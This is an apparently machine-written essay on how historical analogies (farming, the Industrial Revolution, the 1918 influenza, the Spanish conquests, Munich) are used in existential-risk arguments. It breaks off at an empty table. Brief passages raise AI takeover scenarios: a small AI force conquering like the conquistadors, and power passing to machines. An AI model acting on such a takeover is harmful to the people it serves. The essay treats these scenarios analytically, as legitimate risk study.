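# Historical analogies in arguments about existential risk, and what simplifying the history does to them

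## Why people who study existential risk turn to history

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers who study such risks worry about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), among other things. None of these has ever ended humanity, so people who argue about them draw evidence from other events, such as the invention of farming, the Industrial Revolution, the Spanish conquests in the Americas and the collapse of particular states. Historians dispute much of what people commonly say about those events, and an argument based on the common version may or may not hold if that version is wrong.

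### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The current sense of "existential risk" comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, consider this perhaps still the most canonical definition. Its second half covers disasters that people survive. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives the examples of a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

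Even the extinction half of the definition has to specify *premature* extinction, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, since humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Beard and Torres also describe a rival definition that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015, which counts any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to cover cases such as a world tyranny that oppresses people for a long time and then falls.

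A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or impoverishes a large share of humanity but from which recovery is possible. Writers use such terms loosely. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scientific literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) find no single crisp definition of the related term "global catastrophic risk", and they include in it some disasters that end in extinction. The narrower definition separates recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones.

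By that test, every disaster in recorded history was recoverable. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, according to estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, but the population kept growing. Bostrom wrote that wars, epidemics and famines may be "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", since they have not settled the long-term fate of the species. Some critics find this ranking offensive as well as wrong. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that under such a scheme genocide is by definition not an existential risk, because it destroys one kind of human life and not all of it.

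The objection also matters for arguments from history. One estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's review is that epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The peoples that disappeared could not recover, but humanity as a whole survived. Anyone who uses the conquest as a model of extinction is therefore treating what happened to some peoples as a guide to what could happen to everyone. Most of the analogies involve the same step from part of humanity to the whole.

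### No extinction to count

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire, by counting houses and fires. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) call direct estimation impossible because the most relevant data, examples of *Homo sapiens* going extinct, do not exist.

Humans have a long record of survival, and people who study existential risk use it to derive an upper limit on the *natural* risk of extinction. Suppose that the rate of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ per year. Then the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ were 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so higher rates are very hard to believe. A less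 strict standard, which rules out rates that would have given us less than a one in ten chance of lasting this long, lowers the limit to about 1 in 87,000 a year. By the same standard, counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, some two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

There is an obvious worry about this calculation. Only survivors can carry it out. A distortion of this kind, where some cases were more likely than others to be noticed or to last, is a selection effect, and Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pressed the point about disasters that would destroy the whole planet: the Earth's long survival does not show that they are rare, because observers always find themselves somewhere that escaped. (They went on to derive a different bound from the ages of planets, which avoids the problem and comes out at less than one such disaster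 per billion years.)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the human extinction rate had been very high, most of the few lineages that survived long enough to do science would have got there unusually fast, and would look back on a short history. Our long history is therefore evidence against a very high rate. In their simplest model, correcting for this selection effect raises the ceiling on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if science takes a nearly fixed and very long time to develop, with almost no chance of developing quickly, and they find that implausible. They also check the result against species that did die out. The median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record, which implies an extinction rate well below the ceiling.

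So the natural risk is probably small, but hardly anyone in this debate is mainly worried about it. The upper limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history, and 200,000 years without nuclear weapons are no evidence of how long people can live with them. Even natural hazards may now work differently, because a disease that would once have killed only a local population can now spread by plane.

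The most cautious of these ceilings, 1 in 14,000 a year, implies a natural risk of at most about 0.7 per cent over a century. Ord, who helped calculate it, estimates the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, more than twenty times as much. Most of that comes from his estimate of one in ten for AI whose goals do not match ours, and nearly all of it comes from dangers to which the survival record does not apply.

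Ord's estimate of one in six is a judgement, which he offers only as the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to see some guesswork in it. They add that critics have called his figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high, and that a 2008 survey of specialists gave a similar total, a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100. That agreement gives Ord's estimate less support than it seems to, since the survey also collected subjective estimates.

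Snyder-Beattie and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they attempt a firmer estimate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war somewhere between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural rate. The arithmetic is correct, but one input is a politician's impression of a crisis he was in the middle of, and the other is assumed for illustration. Even so, the risk from nuclear war is easier to estimate than the risk from a technology nobody has built yet, because nuclear war has near misses to study.

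Borrowing an image from Bostrom, Beard and Torres ask how we can understand a tidal wave if we have only ever known ripples. One answer is to look at the worst past disasters and ask what they had in common with the catastrophe we fear. This is reasoning by historical analogy. If a new case resembles an old one in some known respects, it may also resemble it in another.

### The two great economic transitions

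Two events dominate these comparisons. The first is the agricultural transition, the shift from foraging to farming, also called the Neolithic Revolution. About 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East began to plant wild wheat, barley, lentils and peas to supplement what they gathered. By replanting seed from the best plants, they gradually bred varieties with larger seeds and better yields, and they bred animals in a similar way. Farming also began independently in east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and several parts of the Americas, and spread from each place over thousands of years. Ord says it cut the land needed to support one person by a factor of a hundred. Towns, writing and states followed slowly, and his list of farming's early achievements covers six thousand years. By 2,000 years ago, the Han dynasty in China ruled sixty million people, about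 ten times the largest number of foragers ever alive at once.

The Industrial Revolution was the change to mechanised, coal-powered production. It began in Britain, and historians conventionally date it from about 1760, though the change took generations and reached different countries at very different times. People had already used wind, water and wood to drive simple machines. Coal held far more energy in a more convenient form, the steam engine turned that energy into motion, and railways carried the products over long distances. According to Ord, 19 out of 20 people before the Industrial Revolution lived on less than two dollars a day in today's prices, compared with one in ten now. The share of people who can read and write has risen from about one in ten to more than eight in ten. Average life expectancy had stayed between 20 and 30 years since farming began, and has now reached 72.

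The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions are called the largest economic changes so far because each altered a basic limit on how people lived. Farming changed how many people a piece of land could feed. On Ord's account, it did little for the average person's income, which stayed near subsistence for thousands of years because population rose along with production. With industry, output began to grow faster than population, and income per person rose and kept rising. Ord also counts the Scientific Revolution of about 400 years ago as a great transition, but it was primarily a change in how people acquired knowledge, and it affected how most of them earned a living only later.

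Ord acknowledges that both transitions were painful. He writes that life in the centuries after people adopted farming generally involved more work, worse nutrition and more disease, and that industrialisation was one of the most destabilising periods in human history.

### Five arguments, and one event on both sides

Five arguments from history come up again and again in debates about existential risk.

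- Technological revolutions harm people before they help them. The gains from farming and industry went largely to later generations, so those who live through the next revolution should expect to bear its costs.
- Past technologies turned out well. People have often predicted disaster from new inventions, societies have usually adapted, and the same will probably happen again.
- Economic growth keeps accelerating. It sped up after farming and again after industry, and if the pattern continues, a further and much faster change may be coming.
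- Small forces have conquered large societies. A few hundred Spaniards overthrew American empires of millions, so an AI system that began with few resources might do something similar to us.
- Societies have collapsed before. Their people seldom expected it, and a global civilisation may be no safer than they were.

People cite the Industrial Revolution both to reassure and to warn. Those who want to reassure use it as the leading example of a frightening change that worked out. Ord quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who complained in 1830 that every generation hears that its best days are over, and asked why people expect decline when they see only improvement behind them. Ord adds that nearly two more centuries of progress have followed, and thinks the burden of proof lies with the pessimist. Those who want to warn use the same period as the leading example of a change that enriched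 a country while it ruined many of the people who lived through it. On this view, factory owners and their great-grandchildren gained, but hand-weavers with no other trade did not.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses history both to warn and to reassure. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and concludes that "long-run growth is likely, but short-run shocks are inevitable". The warning rests on displaced workers, pollution and the political strains caused by concentrated ownership. The reassurance rests on a broader claim that history contains no true singularity (a break so sharp that familiar laws and institutions stop working), only rapid shifts that people eventually learned to govern. Makrehchi supports this claim with seven episodes, from the invention of writing to the internet. One is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the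 Americas after 1492, which he says caused massive demographic shifts but was absorbed by states and markets. Nine-tenths of the indigenous population of the Americas may have died in this episode, so whether "absorbed" is the right word depends largely on whose states and markets are considered.

Ord finds reasons for both optimism and alarm in history. He warns against picking from history to make a tidy story of rising from barbarism to glory, but argues that at the largest scale the trend is towards improvement. The trend he cares about most, though, is the growth of human power. The transitions that brought food, literacy and longer lives also led, in 1945, to a weapon with which humanity might destroy itself, and he dates a new age from its first detonation. A reader can accept his account of two centuries of rising incomes and still share his alarm. Macaulay was answering people who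 expected decline, not extinction, and a society in decline still has people who can say that the pessimists were right. The failed predictions that Ord adds to Macaulay's argument are also about the end of progress rather than extinction.

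## What a historical case can do in an argument, and when simplifying it matters

Macaulay and Ord rely on a long run of failed predictions, because one failed prediction would prove very little. Someone who argues that a small force can defeat an empire needs only one example. How an argument uses the past therefore determines which facts the writer has to get right and which can be simplified without weakening the argument.

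### Five uses of a past case

A past case can serve as an illustration, an existence proof, part of a base rate, a point on a trend, or evidence of what causes what. The 1918 influenza could serve as all five.

A writer might use a historical case as an illustration, describing the overflowing hospitals of 1918 to help readers picture a pandemic. The description makes a claim easier to grasp but gives no reason to believe it, and an invented outbreak would work just as well. Its historical accuracy hardly matters unless readers mistake it for evidence, which is easy to do when the description is vivid.

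The 1918 influenza also reached most of the world before there were passenger airlines, so a new disease can spread worldwide without them. Here the influenza is an existence proof, a single case that shows that something can happen. The case need not be typical, and nobody has to know exactly how many people died, but it has to be a case of the thing in question. The influenza proves that a disease can kill tens of millions of people, but not that a disease can kill everyone. It also doesn't show how often to expect deaths on that scale. People who worry about AI often use the Spanish conquests as an existence proof.

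Suppose somebody lists every pandemic of the last five centuries, finds that one in ten killed more than 1 per cent of humanity, and gives the next pandemic the same odds. (These figures are invented.) The influenza is then one entry in a reference class, the set of past cases we group the new one with, and one in ten is the base rate. The list has to be a fair sample. Chroniclers had more reason to write about terrible outbreaks than mild ones, so a list compiled from chronicles would probably make pandemics look deadlier than they were. The compiler must also decide which pandemics to count, and counting only influenza, or only pandemics since the invention of vaccines, would give a different rate. Two or three entries are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

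Someone else might plot the share of humanity that each pandemic killed, find that the line slopes downwards, and extend it into the future. This extrapolation depends on accurate measurements, especially near the ends of the line. The highest estimate of the toll in 1918 is five times the lowest, and that much uncertainty about one point can greatly change the slope of a short series. Even if the measurements are accurate, the trend will continue only if its causes persist.

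Historians often connect the spread of the 1918 influenza with troop movements at the end of the First World War. A health official who concludes from this that crowded barracks would also spread the next pandemic is using 1918 as evidence for a causal mechanism, so she needs to have the causes right. If the virus would have spread just as fast in peacetime, her conclusion loses its support, even if every date and death toll she cites is correct. Mechanisms appeal to people who study human extinction because a mechanism can operate in a situation that has never arisen before. Humans have never gone extinct, but there may be past examples of the processes that would lead to extinction.

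Many arguments about existential risk combine these uses. The claim that past technologies turned out well mainly uses history as a base rate, and the claim that growth keeps accelerating uses it as a trend. Writers on collapse usually want a mechanism, though a long list of fallen states can look like a base rate. Writers also switch from one use to another under criticism. If critics show that a case was unusual, its defender can reply that it still happened. That reply is fair if the defender also weakens the conclusion from "this will probably happen" to "this could happen".

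### What makes an analogy support its conclusion

Philosophers call the past case in an analogy the source and the new case the target. Every analogy infers a further similarity from known ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling good analogies from bad ones.

Counting likenesses does not work as a rule for judging analogies. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logic as "has the same length as", applied to lines. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this likeness that lines of the same length do too.

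An argument from one historical case to another leaves out a general claim that it depends on, as an example from Aristotle shows. The Thebans' war against their neighbours, the Phocians, was an evil for the Thebans, so the Athenians should not fight their own neighbours, the Thebans. To get from the first war to the second, Aristotle says, we must assume that fighting neighbours is an evil in general. But anyone who accepts that assumption doesn't need the Phocian war, because the advice to Athens follows from the assumption alone. The earlier war can give the assumption some support, but one war doesn't give it much.

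A reassuring argument about pandemics shows how modern accounts deal with the problem. The argument is that humanity recovered from the influenza of 1918, and a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone had deliberately made more dangerous would also be a pandemic, so humanity would recover from that too.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse described analogies using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced. The *positive analogy* is what the two cases are known to share, and the *negative analogy* is how they are known to differ. The *neutral analogy* is whatever we know about the source but do not yet know about the target, including the feature that the person making the argument wants to infer.

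| | Influenza of 1918 | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Spreads from person to person; travellers carry it between continents | The same |
| Negative analogy | Arose naturally; no effective vaccine; no passenger airlines | Somebody designed the pathogen; laboratories can develop vaccines; airlines can carry it |
| Neutral analogy | Most people who caught it survived | Unknown |
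| Inferred feature | Humanity recovered | Humanity would recover |

Hesse required a causal relation between the known similarities and the inferred feature. The pandemic argument lacks one. Person-to-person spread and long-distance travel help explain how far the influenza reached, but not why humanity recovered. A better explanation for the recovery is that most infected people survived, which is in the neutral row.

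Hesse's requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for such cases. He requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the inferred feature. He also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, so the target must not lack anything the connection depended on.

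To apply Bartha's account, we first have to spell out the connection. Most people who caught influenza in 1918 survived, so there were enough people left to grow food, run hospitals and raise children, and the population kept growing. That recovery depended on a low death rate among the infected, but a person designing a weapon might aim for a high one. Unless something prevents that, the argument fails, however many other similarities we list.

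Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any set of general conditions for a good analogy will be complete. Each time philosophers add a condition, he argues, new cases turn up that it does not fit. He thinks a fact about the subject justifies the inference, and that fact differs from one analogy to the next. In his example, Galileo in 1610 saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon, grow, and join the advancing bright edge. Galileo compared them to mountain tops on earth, which catch the sun before the plains do, and calculated that the highest on the moon was about four miles tall. Norton points out that the comparison with the earth was only a convenience, and Galileo could have used a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. The inference relied on a fact about the moon, that its moving dark patches are shadows.

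The pandemic argument would have to rest on a fact about pathogens. There might be a biological limit that stops any disease, natural or designed, from both spreading worldwide and killing nearly everyone it infects. If so, we could infer from that limit, without mentioning 1918, that some people would survive. Without such a limit, the likeness to 1918 gives us no reason to expect recovery. Norton's approach moves the argument from history to biology, which seems right here. It helps less when nobody knows the relevant fact. Norton accepts that we may then have to conjecture it, and that the conclusion is only as secure as the conjecture.

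Engineers can test some of their conjectures. The Reynolds analogy, another of Norton's examples, treats the loss of momentum and heat from a fluid in a pipe as the same process. Its exact form is *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* measures friction and *St* measures heat transfer. Measurements showed that the analogy is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Nobody can test the analogy with the 1918 flu pandemic this way, because that would require rerunning the pandemic with a deadlier virus.

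Hesse, Bartha and Norton disagree about whether general criteria are possible, but they give similar advice for historical arguments, which is to ask why the past case turned out as it did and whether that reason still applies. The answer may justify only a modest conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that calling a hypothesis "plausible" can mean that it has a certain probability, or only that it deserves investigation. Darwin claimed little more than that his comparison between animal breeding and natural selection made his theory worth investigating. He thought the comparison made the theory probable "in some very slight degree". An existence proof also shows that a possibility deserves attention, but it doesn't establish how probable that possibility is.

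### How statesmen have used analogies

Evidence is scarce in foreign policy, though less so than in the study of extinction. Nobody can fight a war twice to see what a different decision would have done. According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, officials in a crisis have only history left to guide them. Historians and political scientists have studied how officials use it.

The historian Ernest May published *"Lessons" of the Past* in 1973. He put the first word in quotation marks because he doubted that most of the lessons were sound. RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) quotes his view that foreign policy makers "ordinarily use history badly", chiefly by treating a new conflict as if it were the last one. According to Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010), May found that they tend to use the first analogy that comes to mind, without looking for others or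 asking how it might mislead them.

Farnam Street gives the example of people who cited Vietnam as a reason to stay out of the 1991 Gulf War, although the terrain in Kuwait and Iraq suited American forces much better. That difference undermines the analogy if terrain explains much of what went wrong in Vietnam. A critic who blamed the failure in Vietnam on unclear aims or fading support at home could have accepted the point about terrain and kept the analogy.

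*Analogies at War*, by Khong (1992), tests whether politicians make their decisions first and look for a historical parallel afterwards. It examines the American decisions of 1965 to intervene in Vietnam, using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. Three analogies mattered most. In the Korean War, American troops had helped to drive back a communist invasion. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and they had to fight him a year later. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French. Korea and Munich could suggest that the United States should fight, and Dien Bien Phu that it might lose.

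Khong concludes that these comparisons influenced the choices and did not merely justify them. In E-International Relations' summary of his account, references to the past help officials define a situation, judge the stakes, find possible responses and weigh their dangers and morality. His evidence is better than public speeches because an official who mentions Munich in a closed meeting is not trying to win votes, though he may still be trying to persuade the president. History & Policy (2016) describes American officials as using history both to make sense of unfamiliar problems and to market their policies.

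Khong also found that officials often chose superficial or irrelevant parallels. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish surface likeness from analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold among different things, whether or not the things are alike. By that definition, the fact that North Vietnam was much weaker than Nazi Germany mattered to the Munich analogy only if it changed what would follow from a concession. The analogy depended on whether giving way would lead to further demands and a larger war, as it had in 1938.

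In *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed remedies. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes several. Before discussing what to do, officials should list what they know about a situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers an analogy, they should write down the likenesses and differences, and May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. For each presumption, they should ask what new evidence would change their minds, which Neustadt and May called Alexander's Question. They should also trace the issue's history as far back as practical and put odds on the outcomes they expect.

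Their main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined those they did use. Comparing a surprise American air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. The advisers dropped parallels with the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade, which proved less useful.

This is weak evidence that careful use of history produces good decisions. Kennedy's advisers could not have been following methods that Neustadt and May published 24 years later, and Donato himself thinks it simplistic to credit historical judgement with ending the crisis. The outcome may also have been partly luck. If Kennedy's own estimate of the odds of war was about right, the same deliberations might well have ended in nuclear war, and historians would then probably have classed them as a failure.

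May's claim that officials "ordinarily" use history badly raises the opposite worry. Disastrous decisions attract more study than uneventful ones, so it is hard to know whether the claim is true or whether we mostly hear about the times officials did use history badly. The lists of likenesses and differences are still sensible because they make people look for facts that could defeat an analogy, though a list alone will not show which of those facts matter.

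### Five harmful simplifications

Every account of the past leaves things out. A history of the 1918 influenza can omit what hospitals charged and still be just as good as evidence of how the virus spread. Omissions do harm when the conclusion depends on what is missing, and this tends to happen in five ways.

A writer may *turn a long process into one event*. The name "Neolithic Revolution" suggests a generation that grew up foraging, took up farming and could compare the two. Some families may have had that experience, but most people living through the transition would have seen only a small part of it. An argument about what one generation will suffer in the next revolution therefore needs evidence about individual generations, not a before-and-after comparison across several thousand years.

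A writer may *average over people who fared differently*. The worldwide death rate from the 1918 flu is the right figure for judging whether humanity was in danger, but it hides the worst-hit places, so it is the wrong one for judging whether a small, isolated community can survive a new disease.

Writers also commonly *state one side of a live dispute as fact*. For example, a writer who says that the influenza killed 5 per cent of humanity is giving only the highest estimate. This does not affect the claim that pandemics can kill enormous numbers of people, but it matters a good deal when measuring whether pandemics are getting less deadly.

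*Choosing cases for their outcome* biases any base rate drawn from them, even if the writer describes each case accurately. Norton notices something similar in logic handbooks, which warn against false analogies with entertaining examples that look foolish because we already know how they turned out. Nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must travel through a medium, since sound waves travel through air and water waves through water. The argument was strong by the standards of the time, but its conclusion was wrong. Readers who saw only such failures would trust analogies too little, and those who saw only Galileo's and Franklin's successes would trust them too much. Similarly, whatever the actual rate of disaster, it will seem low in a collection of false alarms about new technology and high in a collection of ruined cities.

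Finally, a writer may *drop causes that are absent today*. If wartime crowding did much to spread the 1918 influenza, a similar virus should spread less easily in peacetime. This difference supports the reassuring conclusion, so not every difference between cases weakens an analogy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes give some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the argument for life there is stronger for that period because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold.

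### Putting the rival account in place of the simple one

To check whether such simplifications affect an argument from history, a writer can state the historical premise in the form the argument depends on, replace it with the best account that conflicts with it, and see whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, the argument is robust to that historical dispute. If not, the writer has to settle the dispute or make a weaker claim.

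The upper limit on natural extinction risk passes this test, since it is low whether we count from the origin of our own species or of the genus *Homo*. The downward trend in pandemic deaths might not, because raising the 1918 figure from 1 per cent to 5 per cent could flatten or reverse it.

Often a weaker version of the conclusion still holds. If a supposedly typical case turns out to be very unusual, it can no longer indicate how often such events happen, but it may still show that they are possible. The rival account also has to be one that informed people defend on the evidence, because almost any argument would fail if we could replace its history with an invented one.

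An argument can pass this test and still be bad. Humanity recovered from the influenza of 1918 whichever serious estimate of the death toll is right, so that dispute doesn't affect the argument about engineered pandemics. The argument fails because a designed pathogen might lack the feature that made recovery possible. The test can only show whether the history is good enough for the argument. Hesse, Bartha and Norton were asking whether the new case is enough like the old one.

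### Has technology raised existential risk for ten thousand years?

The test is harder to apply when people disagree about what a historical premise means. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, an online essay, tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible, and its main evidence is historical. It begins by observing that every powerful system built so far, from courts to search engines, needs people as working parts. AI may make it possible to build powerful systems that don't. People could then improve every part of such a system by trial and error, which they have never been able to do with human minds, and human power would grow quickly over years or decades. That power might later pass to the machines, but the argument does not depend on this.

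The argument's next step is the historical claim that humans have gained a great deal of power over the past few millennia, and that existential risk is much higher as a result. From this "ten thousand year trendline", the essay infers that another rapid gain in power will, by default, raise risk again, though it allows for exceptions. The trend excludes the risk from AI, because including it would assume the conclusion.

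A reader objected in the comments that the argument was still circular. No technology could have ended humanity until about 1945, so earlier inventions can have raised existential risk only by leading to later ones. Michael Faraday's work on electricity in the nineteenth century, for example, may have contributed to a risk from AI two hundred years later, but only somebody who already believes in that risk will count it as a case of technology causing danger. Past progress is therefore not a precedent that could persuade anyone else. The reader added that most technologies reduce existential risk, because they give people more ways to cope with something like a meteor impact.

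The essay's author replied that existential risk always concerns a catastrophe that has not happened, because otherwise nobody would be here to discuss it. To judge the risk at a given date, we have to ask how close humanity was coming to disaster and how badly it was coordinating. When nations cannot cooperate, developing biological weapons raises the risk, and so does each earlier development that leads to them.

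The charge of circularity is too strong. Nuclear weapons are dangerous and depended on centuries of earlier physics and industry, so someone with no opinion about AI can accept that technology created that danger. But the objection seriously weakens the claim that there is a trend, because showing a trend requires measurements, and it is unclear what anyone is measuring here.

If the risk in a given year means the chance that something already in existence will destroy humanity, then technology added almost nothing to it for nearly ten thousand years, and the line shows a single jump in the middle of the twentieth century rather than a ten-thousand-year trend. If the risk instead means the chance that humanity will eventually destroy itself, given what it has learned so far, the line may start to rise much earlier. But we can draw that line only by working backwards from our present estimates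 of nuclear, biological and other dangers. Faraday's place on it, for example, depends on how dangerous we think later inventions are and how much protection we think others provide. The history is then no longer independent evidence for our estimates, because we used them to construct it.

If the objector is right that technology before 1945 left existential risk unchanged or slightly reduced it, the essay's claim that rapid gains in power raise the risk by default loses most of its historical support. The history would still support a smaller claim, that technology could again give people a weapon with which they might destroy themselves, because it has done so at least once. Ord's version of the argument is less vulnerable to the objection because he dates the new age of danger from the first atomic explosion.

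An argument needs a mechanism to get from "could" to "probably", and the author's reply contains one. It claims that new power is dangerous when the people who hold it cannot coordinate. The Cuban Missile Crisis is some evidence for this. To apply it to AI, one would have to show that AI gives people power on which survival depends, or takes such power from them, and that they would handle it no better than they handled nuclear weapons. Evidence about what AI systems can do and how governments and companies control them bears on those questions far more directly than evidence from ten thousand years of earlier inventions.

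## The argument that technological revolutions harm people before they help them

A new technology can make life worse for the people who live through its arrival even if it doesn't change the chance of extinction. David Manheim (2026), who works on catastrophic risks, argues in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* that farming and industry, the two largest technological changes in history, did this, and that AI probably will too. He accepts that both eventually made people better off, but doubts that this should comfort anyone alive at the start of the next revolution.

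1. Farming harmed most of the people it first affected. It produced more food, but also some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, while the powerful took most of the gains.
2. Industry harmed most of the people directly involved in it, through dangerous work, pollution and disease, although consumers got cheaper goods.
3. AI is a change of the same kind.
4. We should therefore expect a period in which AI does more harm than good, even if things turn out well in the end.

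Historians dispute both historical premises, which depend on evidence such as the skeletons of early farmers and the wages and death rates of industrial Britain. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, rejects the gloomy account of industrialization and its extension to AI. Even if Manheim has the history right, it is unclear how much we can infer about a third technological revolution from two that began badly.

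The third premise takes its wording from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" and compare it with the Industrial Revolution. Manheim accepts the comparison but draws a gloomier conclusion. Garfinkel (2023) writes in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that if AI replaces human labour in most fields, the closest historical parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. If it doesn't, Manheim's two cases may be the wrong comparisons.

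### Ord's claim about long-run progress

Manheim is answering Ord's claim, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), that long-term progress has tended to make people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous. Manheim objects that this omits the transitions. He quotes Ord's sentence without its opening, in which Ord concedes "substantial ups and downs", so the two men disagree less about history than they appear to in the essay.

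Ord's Forethought paper is mainly about whether it would be good for all progress to arrive a year sooner. Let *q* be the quality of life in a given year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, because the sun burns out, for example, then people skip this year's quality of life and get an extra year at the end, at whatever level life has reached by then. The total changes by *q*(final year) − *q*(this year), which is a gain if life has improved. But if progress itself ends humanity, through some weapon that people will eventually invent, the end also comes a year sooner. There is then no extra year, and the total falls by *q*(this year). Ord concludes that the historical evidence for progress, however good, is not enough to decide whether to speed progress up.

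A harmful transition doesn't affect this sum. If life gets worse for a while before it gets better, moving the curve makes the bad period start a year earlier without making it longer or more severe, so it cancels out of the total. Manheim's real objection is to using the total. He notes that Ord's reasoning assumes we should add up everyone's well-being, as total utilitarianism does, and give future benefits the same weight as present ones. A person who lives only through the bad years gets none of the later benefits, and may reasonably want the revolution to come later or not at all.

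The length of Ord's long run is also open to question. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Holden Karnofsky reviewed the 73 charts in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues for progress, and found that only six started before 1700 and only one before 1300. Karnofsky guesses that average life got worse with farming, that nobody knows much about the thousands of years that followed, and that life improved rapidly after industrialisation and is now better than ever. He is tentative about this, and says in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* that if the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy are right, health may have been improving slowly for most of history.

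Ord's sentence is therefore defensible for the last few centuries, but it only weakly supports a general rule that technology improves life. Karnofsky's account supports Manheim on farming more than on industry, because the clear improvement begins with industry. But a worldwide average over two centuries could still hide a few terrible decades in the first factory towns.

### Counting revolutions

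Manheim offers his two cases as a base rate and asks how strong a base rate they make. To quantify this, let r be the share of technological revolutions that harm most of the people they first affect. Suppose that, before looking at any history, every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). If h out of n revolutions then turn out to have been harmful, the probability density of r is proportional to r^h × (1 − r)^(n − h), and the average value of r is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

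Two harmful cases out of two give an expected rate of 3/4. The 95 per cent interval for r, with a 2.5 per cent chance on either side, runs from about 0.29 to 0.99. So the record is compatible with anything from fewer than a third of revolutions being harmful at first to nearly all of them.

Much of that 3/4 comes from the prior, since the formula gives 1/2 with no cases at all. Someone who initially thought harm was rare, as if she had already seen one harmful revolution and nine harmless ones, would add Manheim's two harmful cases to her ten and get 3/12, or 1/4. Manheim similarly argues that with so few cases and so many differences between them, our views about what has changed could easily outweigh the base rate.

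Manheim also admits that farming and industry gave him the idea, so they can't be used to test it. To find other cases, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. It listed farming, writing, metalworking (especially iron), fossil-fuelled industry, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. He first asked about their near-term impact, and the answers omitted the harms; for writing, the answer was "Memory outside the human brain". He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative for most of the people immediately affected, and ChatGPT gave one for all five. He calls this "an admittedly leading question", and adds that the chatbot's knowledge of his previous work biased it further.

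Five out of five would raise the expected rate to 6/7, but that number deserves little trust. A plausible case for harm is much weaker evidence than a finding of harm, and one could very likely make a plausible case that each of the five technologies helped people. The examples also overlap. Writing and iron count as harmful largely because they helped rulers tax, conquer and control farming populations, and Manheim describes the Iron Age as the tail end of the agricultural revolution. If writing and iron are later stages of that revolution, the list contains only three separate examples.

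Manheim grants that vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control are exceptions, which helped people immediately and went on helping. Refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles are arguably exceptions too. Including them considerably lowers the share of technologies that harmed people before helping them.

| Cases counted | Harmful at first | Expected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
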